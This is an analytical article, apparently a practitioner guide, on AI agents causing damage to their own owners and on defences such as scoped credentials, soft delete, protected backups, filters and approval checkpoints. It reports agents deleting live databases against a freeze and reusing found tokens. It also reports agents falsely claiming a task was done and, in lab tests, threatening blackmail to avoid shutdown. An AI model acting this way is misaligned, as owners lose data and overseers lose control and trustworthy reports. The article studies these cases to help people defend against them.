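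The reported loss from the accident has also grown in the retelling. Euronews repeated Aftonbladet's claim that the deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work. Digital Trends then described a re-edit involving hundreds of people and months of lost time, which could be a much larger loss.

### Watching the failures happen

In all these cases the public learned of the loss from the owner or the press, usually with few records. Shapira and colleagues instead set up their own agents in February 2026 and kept logs while twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, names six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two, Doug and Mira, on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an account on the chat service Discord and files that served as its memory. The agents also had email accounts and unrestricted use of the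 command line, in some cases with administrator rights.

The setup was permissive. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant to deal with several users, and untrusted people should not be able to contact them directly. The researchers deliberately ignored that advice to find out what could go wrong, so their results apply best to owners whose setups are similarly permissive.

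Across the paper's eleven case studies, the damage to owners included destructive commands, runaway use of computing resources and denial-of-service conditions, in which a system becomes too overloaded to work normally. In the best-documented loss, an agent wiped the mail setup after a researcher who wasn't its owner asked it to delete an email. Many of the cases involved similar pressure from outsiders, so they are weaker evidence of how agents behave when everyone means well.

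In one case with no attacker, an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered because the instruction hadn't specified when to stop. The owner first asked the agent to devise its own way of keeping track. After several days of adjustments, the researchers restricted it to unread messages. The harm was trivial, but the same omission would be expensive in an agent that pays invoices.

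Shapira and colleagues also explain why an agent might continue when a person would stop and ask. They place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out a well-defined part of a task by itself. At level 3 it would also recognise when a situation was beyond it and hand over to a person. The agent in the mail case could have handed over as soon as it found that it couldn't delete a single email. But the same agents were often too passive. They rarely used OpenClaw's features for working unprompted, and kept asking for detailed instructions even when the researchers had told them to act on their own.

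The study's most useful finding for an investigator is that, in several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, an agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. In the mail case, the agent announced "Email account RESET completed", and the account had been reset, but the email was still there.

A false report of success can turn a small failure into a large one, because the owner doesn't know to start a recovery. Suppose an agent reports on Friday that it has moved a database to a new volume and deleted the old one, but it copied only half the records. If the host allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, as Railway now does, an owner who finds the gap on Monday could be too late. By contrast, Claude Code told its user to stop and read its message because it had broken something, and Baude's agent listed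 the missing files before he had noticed. Owners can't count on agents to report their own mistakes, so someone should check the system itself before the recovery period ends.

### Error or intent

Headlines about "rogue" agents blur the difference between an agent that makes an error and one that knowingly acts against its owner. An agent makes an error when its action would have served the owner's task if some assumption behind it had been true. For instance, the clean-up script would have done what the developer wanted if the mirror had contained no junctions. An agent knowingly acts against its owner when the owner's wishes were in the text it was working from and it used that information to pursue an end the owner would reject. "Knowingly" here describes what the record shows and implies nothing about an inner life. Shapira and colleagues similarly use words like "believed" as shorthand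 for behaviour.

Some conduct falls between error and hostility. An agent can cross a limit it clearly received in order to finish the job its owner set, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it kept inventing emails against instructions. Yue's agent would be another example if the logs showed that it received her order to stop and then issued new deletions. It would have disobeyed her while still clearing out her inbox, which was presumably its job.

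The record can help separate these. A safeguard that the agent wrote into its own script, like the one against symbolic links, is good evidence of error, and so is prompt disclosure of the damage. Erased logs or a made-up explanation would be evidence against it. A false report of completion is ambiguous, because an agent that never checked the result could produce the same message as one that was hiding a failure. The investigator should look for a tool result that contradicted the report. An innocent explanation is less plausible if the agent had already received an error message when it announced success.

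Nothing in the four main cases shows an agent working against its owner. The commands that might rule this out are missing in two of them, and the Swedish case probably didn't involve an agent.

Researchers have elicited hostile behavior from AI models in artificial tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them access to email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models, including Anthropic's own, threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and Anthropic knew of no comparable case in real use.

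The more recent evidence is mostly about unapproved shortcuts. According to Observator News, Anthropic warned in an October 2026 report that models given impossible tasks may adopt unintended and sometimes misaligned strategies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent made-up information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while carrying out test tasks. That is alarming, but the immediate victim was the police, and the model seems to have been trying to complete its task. The incident doesn't show whether a current model would act against the company it works for.

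Whether the agent made a mistake or was trying to cause damage affects what the owner should fix. Better information about the target, such as a list of real file locations, can prevent a mistake but would do little to stop an agent that intended harm, because the agent could use that information to cause it.

### Why nobody can give a rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if potential customers find the number alarming. Before relying on the list, readers therefore have reason to check where Cyera found its cases, what it accepted as damage, whether it merged multiple reports of the same event, and how it established that an agent was responsible.

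The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI systems, groups articles about the same event under one entry, which reduces duplication. But it draws largely on press reports, so it can't include losses that owners don't disclose. A firm has reason not to tell its customers that it let a program delete their records, and someone who restores a folder in five minutes may not think the loss worth mentioning.

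Some published cases turn out to be wrong. A thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, concerned a report that Claude Code kept destroying a developer's unsaved changes. The developer later found that the cause was a tool he had built, which regularly reset the folder to match a remote copy. One commenter asked why he hadn't switched Claude off for ten minutes to see whether the losses continued, which is a sensible test for any repeated loss. The developer corrected the record, but a count of cases made before then would have included his, and one made in mid-October 2026 could easily have included the Swedish television season.

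Even with an accurate count of cases, calculating a rate would require the number of tasks that agents carried out with enough access to do damage, and no public source gives that number. Suppose all 188 of Cyera's cases are genuine and none were missed. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if agents had performed ten million such tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they had performed a billion. If instead only one case in a hundred becomes public, both rates would be a hundred times higher. The published cases provide no basis for choosing between these figures.

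The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Baude's post drew more than two million views, no doubt partly because he is a well-known law professor and the agent's apology was funny. The 48,218-file post collected over 1,400 replies in five days. A routine loss at an accounting firm would have attracted far less attention. Claude appears in most of the deletions described here, but this may be because most programmers were using it for this kind of work, so it doesn't show that Claude is unusually dangerous. Comparing it with its rivals would require usage figures for each model.

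Laboratory studies don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work either. Shapira and colleagues write that they wanted only to show that serious failures can occur, which takes one example, and not to estimate failure rates. *SNARE* counts failures out of a known number of cases, but those cases aren't ordinary work.

The companies that sell agents are better placed to measure the rate of harmful deletions because their systems handle the tool calls and could count both deletions and requests to undo them. An owner with good logs can do something similar on a small scale by counting how many tasks gave an agent the power to delete files and how many ended with someone restoring one. After a few months, the owner would know more about its own risk than it could learn from any list of public disasters, although a small firm might see no serious losses in that time and still be exposed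 to one.

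## Limiting what the agent's credentials allow

Owners can limit what an agent can destroy even if they can't estimate how often it will go wrong. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that its work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this ideal to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for granting access by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, but software can do this for an agent.

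### The agent's own identity

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. They warn against letting an agent use a person's account, which is common and the quickest way to give it access. An agent running under an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, and the logs will record its actions as the employee's.

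The owner can then cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee, which helps if the agent keeps going after being told to stop, as Summer Yue's did. The records also improve. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations need logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

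The burden is mostly administrative, since someone has to create the accounts, keep track of them and close them. Businesses can use existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which defines cryptographic identities for running programs. Consumers have fewer options, because an online shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

A separate identity does not by itself reduce the agent's access. If the dental clinic's IT firm creates an account called "booking-agent" and makes it an administrator, the agent can still delete the bookings, although the log will correctly show which agent did it.

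### The narrowest scope that does the task

Excessive access is normal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for building and testing software) had more privileges than they needed. Much of this unneeded access remains because the people who have it never use it.

An agent may well use access that its task doesn't require. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another token after hitting a credential error.

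*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which an owner can narrow access. Suppose the clinic asks its agent to move Tuesday's appointments to Wednesday:

- Tools: the agent has a booking tool but no payroll tool.
- Calls: it can use the booking tool only at a step that requires it.
- Arguments: it can change only appointments dated Tuesday.
- Data: the tool returns names and times but leaves out medical notes.
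- Delegation: a second agent that drafts the text messages to patients gets no access to the database.

Many products can't set permissions that precisely. Railway's tokens, for example, restrict where a program can act more than what it can do there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes current privilege management in agent programs as limited, citing IronClaw, which has just four permissions for its tools. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request much more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes allow, but the service it connects to has to support the extension.

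Narrow scope also gets in the way of legitimate work. If the clinic's agent finds that one of Tuesday's patients has a linked appointment on Thursday, it has to stop or ask for more access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of these systems should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented, and says the field has no agreed way to do this.

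Limiting credentials also means working out the right scope in advance, and Booth and colleagues ask how to do that when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes computing permissions from the task's text, the agent's role and the organisation's policies when someone assigns the task. It reports that this is feasible, though not yet ready for deployment. However, task descriptions can be vague, and someone could manipulate one to request more access than the owner intended.

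The same paper argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable the agent becomes. Withholding a credential protects the owner only if the agent cannot find another one that gives the same access. PocketOS's agent used a token that somebody had created for different work. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may find such "orphaned credentials". An owner who narrows the agent's token therefore also has to remove old credentials from the places the agent can read.

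Several agents with narrow permissions can do things together that none could do alone. For example, if one agent can read the client list, another can send email outside the company, and the two can exchange messages, they can leak the list. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across the whole organisation before deploying the agents.

Some of these limits depend on parties other than the owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers tie permissions to the current task, that deployers require fresh authorisation for anything outside it, and that cloud platforms supply isolated environments.

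Official standards are at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, but its project page lists no practice guide. The guidelines NIST plans under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* will be voluntary.

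### When the task needs the dangerous permission

Business Today reported that PocketOS had told its agent to clean up unused volumes. If that is correct, a token that couldn't delete volumes would have made the job impossible. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but the agent could have finished the job only if all the unused volumes were in staging. If some were in production, the agent would have needed permission to delete production volumes, which would also have covered the volume holding the customer records.

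The owner could list the exact volumes that the token may delete, but would first have to decide which ones are unused. That is the difficult part of the job, and an owner who has already done it hardly needs an agent to send the commands. Narrow scope can stop an agent from acting outside its task, but it can't make the agent do the task well.

Permission to edit a file can sometimes be as dangerous as permission to delete it. William Baude's agent needed to edit his lecture notes to correct a page number, and a program that can edit a file can usually erase its contents.

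The owner can at least cap the loss from payments. If an agent can spend up to $2,000 a day and somebody reviews its payments once a week, the most it can lose between reviews is 7 × $2,000 = $14,000. A list of approved suppliers would prevent payments to strangers, though the agent could still pay the right supplier twice. A lower daily limit would reduce the possible loss further, but if it were too low, the agent couldn't pay the firm's ordinary bills. The remaining options are to have a person approve the agent's actions or to make them reversible.

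### Short-lived tokens or keys on disk

A key that never expires is convenient because a developer can paste it into a configuration file and forget it. NIST notes that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where any person or program that finds one can use it. A short-lived token stops working after a set time, perhaps 15 minutes. If the PocketOS token had expired when the work on domains ended, Railway would have rejected the agent's command.

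Short token lifetimes require a service that issues new tokens, and work stops when that service fails. A long job may also outlast its token. The issuing service also needs protection, because short lifetimes do little to limit an agent that can request new tokens freely.

Token expiry does not protect against a mistake made while the token is valid. The script in the 48,218-file case reportedly did its damage in 103 seconds, and a single deletion command takes less time.

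NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private cryptographic key. The service then accepts the token only from a program that can prove it has the key. An agent that found the token could not use it unless it also found the key, which might be stored in the same folder.

### Production separated from test

Separating production from test means giving each its own accounts, credentials and storage, so that nothing available in the test environment gives access to production. This protects against an agent that picks the wrong target. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the separation failed because its agent could read a token that also worked in production.

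On a single computer, the owner can run the agent in a sandbox, such as a container that holds only the files and programs the task requires. If the developer in the 48,218-file case had put only the test copy in a container, the script could not have deleted the live project, wherever the junctions pointed.

The owner has to maintain a second version of the system and keep it similar enough to the first for test results to apply to both. Developers often want realistic data for testing, and copying customer records into a less guarded environment creates a privacy risk.

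If the agent deploys finished work to production itself, it needs a production credential, which removes most of the protection gained by limiting its credentials. An owner can instead use a deployment script that the agent can start but can't edit. The script can still install faulty software, including software that deletes data.

### Soft delete

Soft delete helps with almost any mistaken deletion, because it works even when no agent, filter or person catches the mistake beforehand. A 48-hour window for undoing deletions made through Railway's API would have made the PocketOS outage much shorter.

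While a deletion is delayed, the owner keeps paying to store the data. The delay can also be a nuisance when the deletion was right, such as when a customer has asked the firm to erase personal records.

The recovery period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the loss, including weekends. Overwriting a file or emptying a database may bypass the safeguard, since the system doesn't always treat these as deletions.

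Many systems have a second command that permanently removes soft-deleted data, like emptying the recycle bin. An agent told to free up disk space has an obvious reason to use it. An owner who relies on soft delete should therefore deny the agent permission to run this command, even if the agent is allowed to make ordinary deletions.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

An owner can test a backup by asking whether someone with the agent's credentials, and any others the agent could find, would be able to delete it. Railway's volume backups failed this test because deleting a volume also deleted its backups.

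One solution is to keep backups in a separate account and have the backup system log in to production to collect them. The production system then holds no credential for the backups, so an agent working there cannot find one. Another is to let the production system add new backups but not change or delete old ones. Baude had a limited form of this protection, because deleting files from his folder did not delete the earlier versions that Dropbox had kept.

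Backups require storage, a second account and time to practise restoring from them. A firm that backs up every night can still lose up to a day's work, and PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old. If an agent corrupts records gradually and nobody notices, each new backup will contain the faulty data, and the last good one will eventually expire.

Restoring a backup can't undo the leak of a client list or a payment to the wrong account, so the owner needs a way to stop such actions before they happen.

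### Why filters miss owner-harm

A safety filter blocks an agent's proposed actions if they appear harmful. This works reasonably well for a request to write malware, which is suspicious whoever makes it. It works less well for a $40,000 payment to a new supplier, which might be routine for a furniture importer but ruinous for a café.

Zhang and Jiang express the problem formally. Write *c* for the content of an action, and *O₁* and *O₂* for two owners. Then

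$$\exists\, c, O_1, O_2 : \mathrm{Harmful}(c, O_1) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\mathrm{Harmful}(c, O_2)$$

At least one action is harmful for one owner and harmless for another. A filter that checks only the content must classify both cases the same way, so it will misclassify one of them.

Zhang and Jiang go further and claim that such a filter must miss some harmful actions. That doesn't strictly follow, because a filter that blocked every payment would miss no harmful payments. But it would also stop the agent from paying bills, so in practice the owner has to accept some harmful actions getting through, some useful work being blocked, or both.

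Other common defences have related weaknesses. Software that looks for known patterns of personal data can recognise a card number but may miss a confidential merger plan. A system that looks for unusual behaviour needs a record of usual behaviour, which a newly installed agent doesn't have.

### The Owner-Harm experiments

Zhang and Jiang used Nous, a filter that Zhang designed, to study the problem. Nous first applies 46 fixed rules. It lets trivial actions through to save money and sends the rest to a language model, which judges each one by a majority of three votes. A final audit uses six more fixed rules to look for suspicious file contents and sequences of commands.

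On AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests to help with crimes against other people, Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios and blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, where an outsider plants instructions meant to make an agent send money, forward private data or otherwise harm its user, Nous blocked 4 of the 27 injection tasks (14.8%, 95% confidence interval 5.9% to 32.5%). The fixed rules alone blocked one. Nous caught none of the three attempts to leak or change credentials.

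This is partly because Zhang and Jiang derived their rules from patterns in AgentHarm, such as dangerous shell scripts, which also makes the perfect score on AgentHarm less impressive than it looks. AgentDojo's agents use tools with names like *send_money* and *send_email*, which the rules didn't cover. The final audit added nothing because it checked for shell commands and planted files.

Zhang and Jiang tested whether owner-harm was harder to recognise by giving both benchmarks to qwen-turbo, a general language model, with a short prompt asking whether an action was harmful. It identified 62.7% of the harmful AgentHarm scenarios (the paper's count of 110 out of 176 gives 62.5%) and 59.3% of the AgentDojo tasks (16 of 27). Nous's score fell by 85.2 percentage points, while qwen-turbo's barely changed. They concluded that brittle rules caused the fall, rather than any special difficulty of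 owner-harm.

Brittle rules probably explain much of it, but the comparison with the language model is unfair to Nous. On AgentDojo, Zhang and Jiang showed the model the outsider's planted instruction instead of the action the agent was about to take. An instruction to send someone's bank details to a stranger is much easier to recognise as harmful than a transfer that looks like any other. In a small pilot, they gave the model only the tool's name and input values, and its detection rate on AgentDojo fell to 8.3% (one task out of 12). Twelve tasks are too few to measure the model's ability, but the result gives no reason to think it would beat Nous if both saw only the action.

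The general model also wrongly flagged 28 of AgentHarm's 176 harmless scenarios, or 15.9%. If that rate held for the 30,204 calls that Nous checked over 11 days in a later trial at a working company, an owner would get about 4,800 false alarms.

Zhang and Jiang also built their own benchmark of 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios, covering their eight categories of owner-harm. Before the final audit, Nous detected 75.3% of the harmful scenarios and wrongly blocked 3.3% of the harmless ones. The audit raised detection to 85.3%.

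| Category | Harmful scenarios | Detection before the audit | Detection with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, credential leak | 28 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| C2, infrastructure exposure | 50 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| C3, privacy exposure | 28 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| C4, inner circle leak | 28 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| C5, asset destruction | 28 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| C6, exfiltration via tools | 28 | 57.1% | 57.1% |
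| C7, hijacking | 60 | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| C8, unauthorised autonomy | 50 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

All of the improvement from the audit came in the hijacking scenarios. For an owner worried about a repeat of the PocketOS incident, the detection rates for asset destruction (64.3%) and unauthorised autonomy (70.0%) are more relevant. Nous missed 10 of 28 destructive scenarios and 15 of 50 in which the agent acted without the required confirmation.

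Even these figures may be too favourable. Zhang wrote the benchmark after tuning Nous, and he alone labelled all 450 scenarios. Nobody checked whether a second person would agree with his labels. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge these limitations and call the benchmark diagnostic, meaning it shows what Nous can detect among cases its designer had in mind.

Zhang and Jiang tried giving the filter the user's goal as text, so that it could compare the request with the action. Detection on AgentDojo fell from 14.8% to 8.3%. The second figure comes from a pilot with 12 tasks, so it again represents a single detection, compared with about two expected at the earlier rate. This is too small a difference to show that the goal made Nous worse, but there is no sign of the improvement they had predicted. They suspect that the filter needs a structured way to compare the goal with the action, and estimate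 that this would raise detection to between 40% and 60%, though they haven't tested it.

The trial at the company was closer to ordinary use. Nous ran alongside an existing filter and flagged 157 actions that the filter had allowed, many of which sent information to someone outside the owner's circle of trust. It wrongly blocked four. But Zhang judged a sample of the 157 himself, knowing what Nous had decided, so the trial is weak evidence of accuracy.

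AgentDojo is also an imperfect proxy for losses that involved no outsider. An injection puts a foreign instruction in the material the agent reads, and a filter can look for it. When Baude's agent deleted his syllabus, the only instruction came from Baude. These experiments don't measure how well a filter would detect that kind of mistake in ordinary work.

Zhang and Jiang recommend that future benchmarks give both the agent and the filter a structured list of the owner's resources, trusted contacts and authorised actions. If a real owner supplied such a list, a filter could use it to stop an email to a stranger. The list would have been less help in protecting the syllabus, which belonged to Baude and which the agent could access, unless he had listed it as something to keep.

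## Deciding where a person must approve

A human checkpoint makes the agent wait until someone with the relevant knowledge has approved the action. For example, a café's owner can judge whether the business can afford a $40,000 payment, which a filter can't do. Every checkpoint takes somebody's time and attention, so an owner has to choose which actions are worth one.

### Sorting actions by what they could do

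An owner can sort an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, how many people or systems they affect, and how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for approval with an automatic check. As Anthropic describes it, the agent can read and search files freely, because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, where version control should make the changes easy to review. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block each one.

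The reasoning about project files holds only if the project has version control. Most software projects do, but a professor's folder of lecture notes may not.

The owner can then choose between approval beforehand, a delay and a review afterwards. Approval suits an action that nobody can reverse. A delay, such as soft delete, suits an action that can wait, provided somebody will notice a mistake in time. Review afterwards is enough when mistakes are cheap and easy to correct. For the dental clinic's bookings, the result might look like this:

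| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one appointment | Yes, in a minute | One patient | An annoyed patient | Review afterwards, from a daily list |
| Delete old bookings | Yes, during the soft-delete period | All the clinic's records | Days of extra work | Delay, with a notice to someone who would recognise the mistake |
| Text every patient | No | Thousands of people | Confusion, perhaps a privacy complaint | Approval beforehand |
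| Pay a new supplier | Rarely | One bank account | The whole payment | Approval above a set sum |
| Permanently erase deleted bookings | No | All the clinic's records | Possibly the business | Approval by a named person, or no permission at all |

An action that is harmless once can do serious damage when repeated many times. Archiving one email hardly matters, but Summer Yue's agent archived hundreds. A rule that allows small actions without approval therefore needs to limit how many the agent can take in a set period, such as an hour, before a person must approve more.

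### Instructions and enforced checkpoints

If the clinic adds "ask before deleting anything" to its agent's instructions, the model will usually comply, but the database will still carry out any deletion the model issues without asking. If the database instead holds every deletion until the practice manager confirms it from her own account, the protection does not depend on the model's compliance. Owners can tell which kind of protection they have by asking whether the action would still wait for approval if the model ignored all its instructions.

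The approval prompts in coding tools fall somewhere in between. The program stops the command whatever the model does, but the user can turn the prompts off or write exceptions. A user tired of approving Python scripts might exempt every command that starts Python. Since a Python script can delete files or contact a cloud host, that exception would let the agent do almost anything without approval.

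Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such exception for shell commands by June 2026. It counts 5% who allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% with exceptions for Python and similar languages, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice".

An approval check at the cloud host or bank applies to every command, including one from a different agent that has found the same token, whereas an approval prompt in the agent's own program covers only commands sent by that program.

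The system also has to check who is giving the approval. The agent that wiped its own mail setup asked the wrong person for approval. If the agent can read the practice manager's password, it can confirm its own deletions.

### A freeze the platform couldn't enforce

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

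The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, so repeating it could not make it binding. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a real freeze. The agent was also working directly on live data, because the app's development and production versions shared one database. SaaStr accepts some blame for never suspecting that the database was shared.

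The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it enforced a freeze.

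Separating the databases is a much stronger protection. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now cannot modify the production database. Structural changes reach that database when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them.

That is an enforced checkpoint, but it depends on the user understanding the question. When a user renames a column, for example, Replit asks them to confirm that it is a rename, and drops the data if they don't. A professional developer would probably see the danger, but Replit also sells to people who can't program, and they might not. The protection also may not extend to an app that keeps its live data in another company's database, if the agent can reach the password.

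### The missing second approver at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025 involving its own coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting 13-hour interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

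Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that AWS's coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve a change before it takes effect. In this case, however, Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. An approval rule for agents gives little protection if the agent can use the access of an engineer whom the rule doesn't cover.

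Amazon blames "user error" and "misconfigured access controls" and denies that AI caused the outage. It argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with none. That is true, but the role's excess access explains only why the deletion was possible, not why Kiro attempted it. This outage required both the access settings and the agent's choice.

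Amazon also says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. It does not say in its statement whether the engineer approved the deletion, approved a vaguer plan that included it, or had changed the default. An investigator would need to know because each case calls for a different remedy. An engineer who saw and approved the deletion needed better information or a second opinion, whereas one who had turned off the prompts was never asked to approve it.

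Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which indicates that it thought this check was missing. A second reviewer is a sensible remedy for user error, so the change needn't conflict with the claim that user error was to blame, though The Decoder suggests that adding safeguards afterwards casts doubt on it.

The argument resumed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, and Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI. The reference and its removal don't prove that AI caused the outages or that there was a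 cover-up. If senior engineers have to approve every AI-assisted change, they may face so many requests that they stop reading them carefully.

### Meta's unapproved forum post

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The Information reports that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data.

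The data therefore became exposed only after a person acted on the post, a step that Zhang and Jiang leave out of their summary.

An owner sorting actions in advance could easily have missed the danger. A post on an internal forum is simple to delete and visible only to colleagues, so it would seem suitable for review afterwards. Requiring the engineer's approval would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the bad advice. The second employee also had a chance to spot it, and the post was labeled as AI-generated.

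Requiring a person to approve the change that exposed the data would probably have been more useful, because the requirement would have applied whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or a manual. Even that may not have been enough, since Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions that Meta's internal report found additional, unspecified problems.

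Whether the post counts as unauthorised autonomy, C8 in Zhang and Jiang's list, depends on whether anything required the engineer's approval. A control failed if Meta's software was supposed to hold the post back, but no control existed if the engineer only assumed that the agent would ask.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It infers that many users click "approve" by reflex.

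A high approval rate alone can't show that users are inattentive, because an attentive user would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual commands, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Experienced users rely on automatic approval more. According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users used it in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of that study, cautions that some of the rise may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since manual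 approval was the default.

The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole. That is a reasonable way to supervise a long task of reversible steps, but it can't stop a deletion that takes effect immediately.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study described in Anthropic's August article. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.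 The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

In this study, human approval added little to the classifier. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so a system that used both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so someone guarding their own customer records might do far better. Anthropic also makes the product that did best in the comparison. But the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and the artificial setting doesn't easily explain the decline, since the setting stayed the same throughout the session.

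Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Of those in auto mode, 2.4% did. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

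### When approval is still worth having

The best-documented argument against relying on approval is that people get fatigued. Speed is another problem. Approving every command uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, but someone who approves a whole script can't intervene in each of the thousands of deletions it may carry out.

Even a fresh and patient reviewer may be unable to judge the command. The PocketOS agent's request referred to the volume by its ID, so an engineer would have had to look up which environment it belonged to, and a dentist wouldn't have known where to look. Worse, if either approved the deletion anyway, the log would show that approval, which could count against the owner in a later dispute over fault.

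These are good reasons not to ask for approval hundreds of times a day, but weaker reasons not to ask twice a week with a question the reviewer can answer. The clinic's manager can't assess a line of code, but she can answer "Delete the live bookings database? It holds 41,000 records, and the last backup is nine days old."

The system should generate that question from its own records. An agent that has mistaken production for staging will describe its command as a staging clean-up, and a reviewer who reads only that description will approve the wrong thing. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into allowing a bad action. Anthropic also gives the classifier independent facts, such as the state of a Git repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

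A good reviewer, human or automated, compares the action with the request. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. A classifier blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request.

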